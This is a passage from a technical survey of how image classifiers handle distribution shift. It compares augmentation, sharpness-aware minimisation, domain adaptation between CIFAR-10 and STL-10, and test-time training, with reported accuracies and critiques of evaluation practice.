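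Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used some technique meant to increase robustness. Among the models with non-standard training, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10.1. One measure therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. No single type of corruption reliably predicted robustness to all the natural shifts. Robustness to brightness changes and to Gaussian blur correlated better than most with accuracy on new datasets, but training on either gave models little effective robustness on those datasets.

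Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (*The Many Faces of Robustness*, 2020) set out to show that artificial augmentation can help on real pictures. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They also introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training picture through an image-to-image network built for compression or sharpening while randomly disturbing its weights and internal signals. This produces a distorted but recognisable picture, and the classifier trains on both the original and the distorted picture.

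A standard ResNet-50 had an error of 63.9% on ImageNet-R. AugMix reduced this to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%. On ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, error was 7.9% for the standard network and 8.0% with both methods, so better accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain the gain of more than ten points on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and every method that helped with synthetic corruptions also helped with these.

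Results on their other two datasets were less encouraging. One consists of shop fronts from Google StreetView, with training pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico. A standard network's error rose from 27.2% on test pictures from those countries to 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error on French pictures to 55.4%, but DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. The other dataset shows clothes at different sizes, angles and degrees of concealment. Augmentation improved scores on it by about as much as the improvement on ordinary test pictures would suggest. Even Random Erasure, which is similar to Cutout and imitates hidden objects, raised the score for heavily hidden clothes only from 41.2 to 42.6, less than a method that repaints pictures in artistic styles (43.2).

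The two groups disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Taori and colleagues themselves tested the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet-R and found 11.2 points of effective robustness. Their earlier claim that robustness to an average of many corruptions is a poor guide to robustness on natural shifts is compatible with what Hendrycks and colleagues showed, which is that particular augmentations help on particular natural shifts.

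Whether AugMix and DeepAugment help seems to depend mostly on the kind of shift. Renditions and blurry photographs differ from the training pictures in texture and fine detail, which both methods also alter. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs whose textures should be much like those of the originals. French shops differ from American ones in their architecture, and distorting pictures of American shops doesn't reproduce that difference.

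CIFAR-10.1 is much closer to ImageNetV2 than to ImageNet-R, so AugMix's poor results on CIFAR-10.1 are unsurprising. AugMix might be more likely to help on STL-10 and the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, because their images were originally larger and were downsized differently, which may have changed their fine detail. A fair test on those two sets would compare a network trained with AugMix to an ordinary network with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy.

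Newer studies have done little to settle the matter. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested a wide range of measures for ranking trained CIFAR-10 networks and found that a measure that is useful on clean images may not be useful on corrupted ones. They limit their conclusions to corruptions and similar artificial changes. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested on both corruptions and new photographs. Their ordinary ResNet-18 scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10, 88.5% on CIFAR-10.1, 82.2% on CIFAR-10.2 and 76.4% on the most severe corruptions. The drop on CIFAR-10.1 for ordinary training is therefore about as large as it was in 2018 (the expected score is 89.0%). But Hazratian and Zia were looking for warning signs in a network's internal features, and did not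 test whether training that helps with corruptions also helps with new photographs.

### Regularisation and flat minima

Regularisation means changing training to discourage a network from fitting the training pictures too closely. Retuning two common kinds, dropout and weight decay, barely improved accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. In Recht and colleagues' list of networks, DARC, a 29-layer ResNeXt with an extra penalty meant to improve generalisation, did no better on CIFAR-10.1 than a ResNeXt of the same depth without the penalty, which scored 96.4% on CIFAR-10 and 89.6% on CIFAR-10.1. A PyramidNet trained with ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the network's layers during training, scored 96.9% and 92.3%, while the better of two plain PyramidNets scored 96.3% and 90.5%. The expected CIFAR-10.1 scores for these two networks are 92.2% and 90.9%, so ShakeDrop seems to have moved the network along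 the line relating accuracy on the two test sets.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a more recent approach. Think of the training loss as a landscape whose height depends on the network's weights. Ordinary training looks for a low point. SAM looks for a low point in a flat area, where small changes to the weights $\theta$ don't raise the loss $L$ much:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\leq\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

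At each training step, SAM first moves the weights by $\epsilon = \rho\,\nabla L(\theta)/\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$, a step of length $\rho$ (commonly 0.05) in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient at the moved weights and uses it to update the original weights. Because each step computes the gradient twice, training takes about twice as long.

The argument for SAM under distribution shift is that new images change the loss landscape slightly. A network in a sharp minimum may then have a higher loss, while one in a flat minimum will still be close to its lowest loss. This argument depends on the shift affecting the loss in roughly the way that a small change of weights would.

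The evidence for SAM comes mostly from ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) proposes a variant that controls how far the loss rises instead of how far the weights move. It beats SAM by 1.3 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but the training and test images there come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses Cutout in its main CIFAR training runs, on the grounds that an improvement over strong augmentation is worth more. That is sensible, but a good CIFAR-10.1 score from such a network could not be attributed to SAM without a second network trained with Cutout alone for comparison.

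*Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM. It reports that SAM roughly halved the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, and that SAM generalised much better to shifted data. However, the scores for shifted data measure how well the network's outputs separate those data from ordinary test pictures. One of the shifted datasets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers, which have no correct CIFAR-10 label. The scores are therefore evidence about detecting unfamiliar pictures, and they don't show that a SAM network would label more CIFAR-10.1 pictures correctly.

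Some results cast doubt on the link between flatness and OOD accuracy. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks with mixup for 200, 400 and 800 epochs. Longer training led to sharper minima and lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. This is consistent with the flat-minimum argument, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, and accuracy under added Gaussian noise did not follow the same pattern. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), networks trained with augmentation reached sharper minima than those trained without it. If augmentation usually improves accuracy while making minima sharper, flatness can't fully explain accuracy.

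Nakai and colleagues found that sharpness measures were among the better guides for choosing networks with a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images, though results varied with the architecture. They note that a network can have a small gap because its training accuracy is low, so the network with the smallest gap may not be the most accurate.

### More pictures like the source

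If 50,000 pictures don't cover enough variation, more of the same kind might help. Labels are expensive, so a common method is self-training. A first network, the teacher, learns from the labelled pictures and then labels a large unlabelled collection. A second network learns from both:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) + \frac{w}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell\big(f(u_j),\hat{y}_j\big)$$

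The $u_j$ are the $k$ unlabelled pictures, the $\hat{y}_j$ are the teacher's labels for them, and $w$ sets how much these pictures count. The second network can learn from a wider range of pictures than the teacher did, but it also learns some of the teacher's mistakes. For CIFAR-10, the natural source of extra pictures was Tiny Images, which has since been withdrawn. Anyone using it would first have to remove the CIFAR-10.1 pictures.

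The clearest measurement on CIFAR-like data is of the effect of adding labelled training images. In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained a small Wide ResNet on the CIFAR half of CINIC-10 and tested it on the ImageNet half, then did the reverse. More training images lowered the error in both directions. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding that training on larger subsets of CIFAR-10 raises accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 along the same linear trend.

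More data of the same kind did not always help with larger shifts. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from cats, using upright pictures and pictures rotated by 60 degrees. More data reduced the error on test pictures at angles close to those in training, but at large angles the error stopped falling steadily and sometimes rose.

Taori and colleagues found that cutting the ImageNet training set to between a half and a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNetV2. NoisyStudent, a network self-trained with 300 million extra pictures from a Google collection, had 1.1 points of effective robustness, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same collection had none. The extra pictures came from outside ImageNet, so using them is closer to pretraining on outside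 data than to adding more source images.

A generator trained on the CIFAR-10 training set can produce new pictures of each class to add to the training data. It is trained on only the same 50,000 pictures, so it can recombine what they contain but has no information about what is missing. A generator trained on pictures from the web has such information, but using it breaks the rule against outside data. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) proposes targeted augmentation with diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise. To show effective robustness, such a method would need a generator trained on CIFAR-10 alone and higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 or STL-10 than a network that matches it on CIFAR-10.

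### Methods that need several environments

Some methods compare several training environments, which are sets of labelled pictures collected under different conditions, to try to identify which features will remain useful after a shift. If 90% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 60% in another, the comparison shows that grass is a spurious correlation, while a cow's shape is equally useful in both.

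Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this idea into a constraint. It splits the network into a part $h$ that computes features and a last layer $v$ that turns them into a label. Writing $R_e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, it solves

$$\min_{h,v}\ \sum_e R_e(v\circ h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v \in \arg\min_{v'} R_e(v'\circ h)\ \text{ for every } e$$

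The constraint requires the same last layer to be the best choice in every environment. If the best use of grass differs between environments, the features can't include grass in a form the last layer relies on.

With CIFAR-10 as the only environment, the constraint does not change the solution. Ordinary training minimizes the loss over the features and last layer together, so at the minimum the last layer is already the best one for its features, as the constraint requires.

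Group-robust training has a similar problem. It minimises the loss of whichever group of training pictures has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R_g(\theta)$$

If there is only one group, this is ordinary training. One could divide CIFAR-10 into groups by class or by the original search keyword. Recht and colleagues proposed a model in which CIFAR-10.1 differs from CIFAR-10 only in having more hard pictures. Under that model, dividing by difficulty would be the right approach. But nobody has labelled the training pictures as easy or hard, and large networks usually classify all of them correctly by the end of training. The worst group then has almost no loss left to reduce, even if similar pictures cause many errors at test time.

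Zhang and colleagues define a test distribution as OOD if no mixture of the training environments can produce it, and they prove tighter error bounds for distributions that such a mixture can produce. With a single training environment, the only possible mixture is that environment itself, so CIFAR-10.1 is OOD by this definition, however similar it looks.

Rotated or recoloured copies could serve as extra environments, but the network would learn from them only which features survive those changes. The 10,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10.2 would make a more natural second environment, though using them means training on more than CIFAR-10. Even several real environments may not be enough. Taori and colleagues cite a survey by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training matched or beat eight algorithms designed to learn from multiple environments.

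## Domain adaptation between CIFAR-10 and STL-10

Engineers who know where people will use a classifier often have plenty of images from that setting but no labels for them. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains on these unlabelled target images together with the labelled source images. Researchers call each distribution a domain. An adapted network has to suit only one target, whereas cutout, mixup and the other source-only methods have to produce one network for any shift. Adapting to a new target requires training again.

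The better domain adaptation methods of 2017 to 2019 raised accuracy by about 4 to 7 percentage points when adapting from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, and by 10 to 18 points when adapting from STL-10 to CIFAR-10. Much of the larger gain probably comes from having ten times as many images to learn from, and would have appeared even if the two datasets had the same distribution.

### Nine classes and two directions

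Most papers on this pair follow the protocol of *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (French, Mackiewicz and Fisher, 2017), which removes the frogs from CIFAR-10 and the monkeys from STL-10 and shrinks the STL-10 images to 32 by 32 pixels. The nine shared classes have 45,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and 4,500 in STL-10 (*Domain Confusion with Self Ensembling for Unsupervised Adaptation*, 2018). The network trains on the training images of both datasets, with labels only for the source. The target's test images are used only for scoring, unlike in test-time training.

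French and colleagues also trained networks with labels from each dataset alone and tested them on both:

| Labelled training images | Accuracy on STL-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (45,000) | 75.2% | 89.8% |
| STL-10 (4,500) | 71.0% | 59.1% |

The main trouble with STL-10 as a source seems to be its shortage of labels. The network trained on STL-10 gets 59.1% on CIFAR-10, about 31 points below the accuracy from training on CIFAR-10's own labels. But it gets only 71.0% on STL-10 itself, so moving to CIFAR-10 lowers its accuracy by just 12 points. The network trained on CIFAR-10 drops nearly 15 points when tested on STL-10. Either drop could partly reflect one test set being harder than the other.

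A network trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images is more accurate on STL-10 than one trained on STL-10's own labelled images. The STL-10 network is therefore easy to beat, although papers often present a network trained on target labels as the best achievable result.

### The Ben-David bound

A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues from 2010 lies behind many adaptation methods. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, state it as follows. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce, and let $\epsilon_s(h)$ and $\epsilon_t(h)$ be the source and target errors of a classifier $h$. Then for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

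$$\epsilon_t(h) \le \epsilon_s(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\epsilon_s(h') + \epsilon_t(h')\big]$$

The distance between the domains depends on how often two classifiers disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim s}\big[h(x)\ne h'(x)\big] - \Pr_{x\sim t}\big[h(x)\ne h'(x)\big]\Big|$$

The distance is large if some pair of classifiers gives nearly the same answers on source images and very different answers on target images. The last term of the bound is the best joint error, the smallest total error that any single classifier makes on the two domains. If the source error is 5%, half the distance is 10% and the best joint error is 8%, the target error is at most 23%.

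To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. If $h$ is wrong on a target image, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $\epsilon_t(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_t(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the distance. They can disagree on a source image only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most $\epsilon_s(h) + \epsilon_s(h^*)$.

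The bound implies that a method should keep the source error low and compute features in which the two domains look alike. Those features should also keep the information a good joint classifier would need, but nobody can measure the joint error without target labels.

For large networks, the bound may guarantee nothing. If the two datasets share no images and $\mathcal{H}$ is rich enough, $\mathcal{H}$ contains two classifiers that agree on every CIFAR-10 image and disagree on every STL-10 image. Half the distance is then 1, so the upper bound on the error is at least 100%.

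Shu and colleagues show by construction that matching the features of the two domains doesn't remove the problem. For example, if cats and dogs are equally common in both domains, a flexible network could give target cats the features of source dogs, and target dogs the features of source cats. The features of the two domains then have identical distributions and the source error can be zero, yet the network gets every target image wrong. For any classifier that uses these features, the source and target errors add up to 100%, so the best joint error is 100%.

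Shu and colleagues also checked whether the two measurable quantities predict target accuracy in practice. They adapted a network from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to the house numbers of SVHN, and applied feature matching at different layers. At one layer, the estimated difference between the domains was 0.012, source accuracy was 97.0% and target accuracy was 40.0%. At the next layer down, the estimated difference was 0.235, source accuracy was 99.3% and target accuracy was 57.9%. The second network was therefore about 18 points more accurate on the target, even though its domains matched far less closely by this estimate. The two estimates come from different layers, so they are only roughly comparable.

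### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training, from Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), is the method that follows the bound most directly. "Adversarial" here refers to two parts of a network with opposing objectives, not to altered test images.

The network has a feature extractor $f$, a label classifier that takes its features as input, and a discriminator $D$ that estimates the probability that an image comes from the source. Training minimises

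$$\mathcal{L}_y + \lambda_d\,\sup_D\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim s}\big[\ln D(f(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim t}\big[\ln(1-D(f(x)))\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the usual classification loss on labelled source images. The discriminator's weights change so as to tell the domains apart, while the feature extractor's weights change so as to make that harder. Ganin and Lempitsky do both in one pass with a gradient reversal layer. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the same signal that improves the discriminator pushes the features towards confusing it.

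The method improves accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. In Shu and colleagues' implementation, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.1% on STL-10 and from 62.6% to 62.7% on CIFAR-10. The opposing objectives are also hard to balance, and training can fluctuate or diverge.

### Reconstructing target images

Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reconstruction-Classification Networks for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, dropped the discriminator. Their network, DRCN, has an encoder that feeds both a label classifier and a decoder. The classifier trains on source images, and the decoder learns to rebuild clean target images from noisy copies. The objective is

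$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j}\big\|x_j^t - f_r(\tilde{x}_j^t)\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the classification loss, $\tilde{x}_j^t$ is a noisy copy of the target image $x_j^t$, and $f_r$ is the encoder followed by the decoder. Training alternates between passes over the source images, which update the encoder and classifier, and passes over the target images, which update the encoder and decoder. The encoder therefore has to keep information that describes target images as well as information that separates the source classes.

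DRCN raised accuracy from 63.6% to 66.4% on STL-10 and from 54.2% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. Its STL-10 result almost equals the 66.5% that the same kind of network reached when trained with STL-10's own labels, but 66.5% is itself low. Ghifary and colleagues also left out automobiles and used eight classes. Later papers list their figures beside nine-class results, a comparison that if anything favors DRCN, since the task is easier when the network doesn't have to distinguish cars from trucks.

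DRCN did worse when it also reconstructed source images (64.6% and 55.3%). Ghifary and colleagues argue that unlabelled source images add nothing useful. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019) instead argue in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* that training on reconstruction in both domains can drive them further apart, because rebuilding pixels requires information about brightness and overall appearance, which is often what separates the domains.

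### A student and a teacher

French and colleagues used two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Gradient descent updates the student's weights $s_i$, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

$$t_i = 0.99\,t_{i-1} + 0.01\,s_i$$

At each step, the student trains on a batch of labelled source images. Both networks then classify the same batch of target images, with different random noise, small translations and horizontal flips applied for each network. The training loss includes the squared difference between their predicted probabilities, so the student learns to match the teacher's predictions despite these changes. The averaged teacher's predictions are more stable than the student's, and its correct predictions can spread to similar images that the student still misclassifies.

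This loss can also spread wrong answers. When French and colleagues increased its weight on a fixed schedule, the method reached 80.1% accuracy on STL-10 but only 18.3% on CIFAR-10, not far above the 11% expected from random guessing among nine classes. They then applied the loss only to target images for which the teacher's highest class probability was at least 0.968. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 74.2%, and accuracy on STL-10 was 79.7%.

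### Virtual adversarial training and refinement

Shu and colleagues start from the cluster assumption, which is that images form clusters and each cluster belongs to one class. A good decision boundary should then run through the gaps between clusters. A model can locate those gaps using unlabeled target images.

Their method, VADA, adds two losses to domain-adversarial training. The first is the entropy of the network's predictions on target images:

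$$\mathcal{L}_e = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim t}\big[h(x)^\top \ln h(x)\big]$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities. A 50–50 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 split has one of 0.06. Lowering it makes predictions more confident and moves the boundary away from the target images. But a flexible network could be confident at every training image and change its answer right next to it. So the second loss penalises such changes:

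$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(x)\,\|\,h(x+r)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two lists of probabilities differ, and $r$ is the small change to the image that alters the prediction most. This method, called virtual adversarial training, resembles training on adversarial inputs but needs no labels, because it compares the network's prediction on the changed image with its prediction on the original.

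DIRT-T then refines the VADA network without the source images. A classifier that must suit both domains may be slightly wrong for each, so DIRT-T keeps only the two losses on target images. It minimises them in rounds, with a penalty for moving too far from the predictions of the previous round:

$$\lambda_t\,(\mathcal{L}_v + \mathcal{L}_e) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim t}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_{n-1}(x)\,\|\,h_n(x)\big)\big]$$

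Each network $h_n$ thus has its predecessor $h_{n-1}$ as a teacher. Without that penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall at once.

VADA raised accuracy from 63.6% to 73.5% when adapting from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, and DIRT-T raised it to 75.3%. VADA raised accuracy from 76.3% to 80.0% when adapting from CIFAR-10 to STL-10. Shu and colleagues report no DIRT-T result for adapting to STL-10 because they found 4,500 target images too few to estimate the entropy reliably.

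"A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation" also reports results with the brightness and contrast of each colour channel normalised in every image. This normalisation made the adapted networks less accurate on this pair, but the experiments that removed parts of the method one at a time used it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.6% after training on source images only, 68.6% with VADA minus its virtual adversarial loss, 71.4% with full VADA and 73.3% with DIRT-T. On STL-10, VADA was slightly more accurate without the virtual adversarial loss (79.1%) than with it (78.3%).

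VADA's settings for this pair give the discriminator a weight of zero in both directions, so its results here involve no explicit feature matching. Self-ensembling doesn't use a discriminator either. For CIFAR-10 and STL-10, at least, learning the structure of the target images seems to matter more than matching features across domains, which is the main recommendation people draw from the Ben-David bound.

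### Rotations, quadrants and flips

Sun and colleagues gave the network extra tasks whose answers come from the images themselves. It has to predict whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which quadrant a patch came from, and whether a picture is upside down. Each task has its own last layer on top of shared features:

$$\min\ \mathcal{L}_0(S) + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\mathcal{L}_k(S,T)$$

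The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_0$ is computed on the labelled source images $S$, and each extra loss $\mathcal{L}_k$ is computed on both $S$ and the target images $T$. The extra last layers are only linear, so the shared features must capture most of the information the extra tasks need in both domains. To tell that a horse is upside down, a network needs features for legs and heads, which also help it name the animal.

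With the rotation task alone, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 81.2% on STL-10 and from 56.1% to 65.6% on CIFAR-10. With all three tasks, it reached 82.1% on STL-10 and 74.0% on CIFAR-10. Rotation failed on house numbers because the network could determine the orientation from neighbouring digits at the edge of the picture without using the digit in the middle.

In two studies, target images helped only when the network learned from them and from the source labels at the same time. Sun and colleagues found that learning these tasks first and then training on source labels gave almost no benefit. When Ghifary and colleagues pretrained a network to reconstruct target images before training it on source labels, it scored 61.9% on STL-10, below their source-only network.

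### How much the target images contribute

| Method | CIFAR-10 to STL-10: source only → adapted | Gain | STL-10 to CIFAR-10: source only → adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial (Ghifary and colleagues, eight classes) | 63.6 → 66.1 | 2.5 | 54.2 → 56.9 | 2.7 |
| DRCN (eight classes) | 63.6 → 66.4 | 2.8 | 54.2 → 58.9 | 4.7 |
| Domain-adversarial (Shu and colleagues) | 77.0 → 78.1 | 1.1 | 62.6 → 62.7 | 0.1 |
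| Self-ensembling | 75.2 → 79.7 | 4.5 | 59.1 → 74.2 | 15.2 |
| VADA | 76.3 → 80.0 | 3.7 | 63.6 → 73.5 | 9.9 |
| VADA, then DIRT-T | no result | | 63.6 → 75.3 | 11.7 |
| Self-supervision, three tasks | 75.6 → 82.1 | 6.5 | 56.1 → 74.0 | 17.9 |

Source-only accuracies on STL-10 range from 63.6% to 77.0%, a wider spread than any gain from adapting from CIFAR-10 to STL-10. Without adaptation, Shu and colleagues' network beats DRCN by about ten points. Differences in tables that list only adapted accuracies, as many do, therefore mostly reflect network design.

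Augmentation can also pass for adaptation. French and colleagues ran the same comparison with pixel noise alone and with translations and flips added:

| Training | On STL-10 | On CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Source only, noise | 72.8% | 51.9% |
| Source only, noise, translations and flips | 75.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-ensembling, noise | 77.5% | 71.7% |
| Self-ensembling, noise, translations and flips | 79.7% | 74.2% |

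On CIFAR-10, translations and flips add 7.2 points without any target images. Comparing the last row with the first overstates the gain from adaptation because it includes this effect. The difference between those rows is 22 points, but the gain at equal augmentation is 15. On STL-10, the difference is 6.9 points and the gain at equal augmentation is 4.5.

Even with equal augmentation, some of the gain may come from the extra losses acting as regularisation rather than from the target images. *Deep Discriminative Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) trained on source images alone, with and without its unsupervised loss, and found that the loss improved target accuracy. VADA's settings from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 apply the virtual adversarial loss to source images as well as target images, so part of its 3.7-point gain may also come from regularisation. French and colleagues suspect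 the same effect, because self-ensembling beat the network trained on STL-10's labels by almost nine points.

The gains in adapting from STL-10 to CIFAR-10 are too large for that explanation alone. But a network with 4,500 labelled images would probably benefit from 45,000 unlabelled images of the same kinds of object even if both sets came from the same collection. This would be ordinary semi-supervised learning, the field self-ensembling comes from. Testing the adapted networks on STL-10 as well would help separate the two effects. If accuracy there rose about as much as on CIFAR-10, the target images would have made the classifier better in general, and its effective robustness might be close to zero. The published results tables for this pair give only target accuracy.

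### Choosing settings without target labels

All these methods have settings to choose, such as the weights of the losses and the length of training. Researchers usually try several and keep the best on labelled validation images, but unsupervised adaptation has no target labels to validate with. Sun and colleagues complain that earlier papers are often unclear about how the settings were chosen.

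Shu and colleagues say that they tuned each task on 1,000 labelled images from the target's training set. With normalised images, they considered two values for each of three weights and four lengths of training, for a total of 32 combinations. The scores come from separate test images, so they aren't inflated by chance success on the 1,000 tuning images. They are still higher than someone without labels could expect to get, because that person would sometimes pick a worse combination. The size of the gap is unknown because they report no run tuned without labels. Anyone who has 1,000 labelled target images could also train on them, so a fair baseline would do so too.

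Choosing settings by their accuracy on the test images inflates the reported accuracy in a second way. Suppose 32 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%. On STL-10's 7,200 test images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.47 points, and the highest of 32 independent measurements would on average be about one point too high. The real figure is smaller because all the settings are tested on the same images, but differences between training runs raise it again. *Stein Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports each method's highest accuracy on each domain, which favours methods whose results vary a lot between runs.

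The larger danger is that some settings fail outright. Self-ensembling's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.3% or 74.2%, depending on whether it used the confidence threshold. Adding small random stretches and rotations to its augmentation lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.2% to 69.9% and raised it slightly on STL-10. Both choices are easy when target labels are available to measure accuracy.

Several papers propose substitutes. Ghifary and colleagues chose DRCN's loss weight by accuracy on source validation images and stopped training when the reconstruction loss levelled off. French and colleagues stopped training when the share of target images passing the confidence threshold was highest. Sun and colleagues computed the distance between the average source features and the average target features after each pass through the data. They divided this distance and the source validation error by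 their respective lowest values, then kept the network with the smallest sum. The distance is a more trustworthy check because their training never minimises it directly.

Each substitute can miss errors. A network can be confident and wrong, as French and colleagues saw when one of their networks came to label most house numbers as "1". The average features of the two domains can also match even when the classes are swapped. Sun and colleagues describe their rule as a heuristic without statistical guarantees. When they adapted from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, test error levelled off smoothly, so the exact stopping point mattered little.

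### Later results and other benchmarks

Accuracy in adapting from STL-10 to CIFAR-10 kept rising for a few years. *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) reports 75.2%, and an improvement from 77.0% to 81.7% in the other direction. *Virtual Mixup Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) combined a form of mixup with DIRT-T and reached 80.6% on CIFAR-10.

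The highest figure for this direction appears to be 86.1%, from *E-ADDA* (2022). It claims a lead of 9.7% over the second-best method in its comparison, so that comparison left out the 80.6% from three years earlier. *E-ADDA* also used a ResNet-50, which is much larger than the networks of Shu or French and colleagues, so some of its lead may come from the larger network rather than from adaptation. *Connect, Not Collapse* (2022) included STL-10 to CIFAR-10 in a study of contrastive learning, alongside larger benchmarks.

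Adaptation research seems to have moved to other datasets since then. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) compares methods on Office-31, which has photographs of office objects from an online shop and two kinds of camera. *Stein Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* uses Office-31 and VisDA-2017, where the source images are computer renderings and the targets are photographs. *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Representation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) ranks methods on digits and on DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images that includes sketches, paintings and clip art.

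Papers still use CIFAR-10 and STL-10 outside adaptation between the two. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) tests networks trained on CIFAR-10 on STL-10 without adapting them. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) adapts from CIFAR-10 to the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C through milder ones. In its comparison, an unadapted Wide ResNet averages 56.5%, and gradual self-training with four stages raises this to 68.0%.

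The newer benchmarks are more varied than CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but their results are hard to apply to that pair. Networks for Office-31 and VisDA-2017 are commonly pretrained on ImageNet, as Ghifary's and French's were, and STL-10's labelled images come from ImageNet.

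## Test-time training

Domain adaptation needs a collection of target images at training time and a new round of training for each target. Test-time training instead adjusts an already trained network when it receives an image to classify. The image has no label, but it carries some information about the distribution it came from, and test-time training uses that information to update the network before classifying the image.

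Test-time training methods remove many errors on corrupted images but far fewer on CIFAR-10.1. The best-known result there is an accuracy gain of 0.8 percentage points, or 16 more images classified correctly. Another method, which does better on corrupted images, gives no improvement on CIFAR-10.1.

### Predicting the rotation before the class

Rotation prediction, which helped networks adapt between CIFAR-10 and STL-10, can supply a training signal from a single test image, because the program that turns the image knows the right angle. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, use a network shaped like a Y. Its shared layers, with weights $\theta_e$, compute features. One branch, with weights $\theta_m$, predicts the class, and the other, with weights $\theta_s$, predicts the rotation. Training on the source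 images minimises the sum of the two losses:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+\ell_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\Big]$$

For each test image $x$, the procedure is then:

1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of $x$, turn them, and compute the rotation loss $\ell_s$.
2. Move the shared weights a small step against its gradient, $\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \eta\,\nabla\ell_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$, with $\eta = 0.001$.
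3. Repeat with fresh copies, for ten steps in all.
4. Classify $x$ with the new shared weights and the old class branch.
5. Put the shared weights back to their trained values.

The online version of test-time training keeps the updated weights from one image to the next instead of resetting them, and takes only one gradient step per image. Information therefore accumulates over the stream, which makes sense if the images come from a distribution that is fixed or changes slowly. The standard version adapts to each image separately, so the order of the images doesn't matter.

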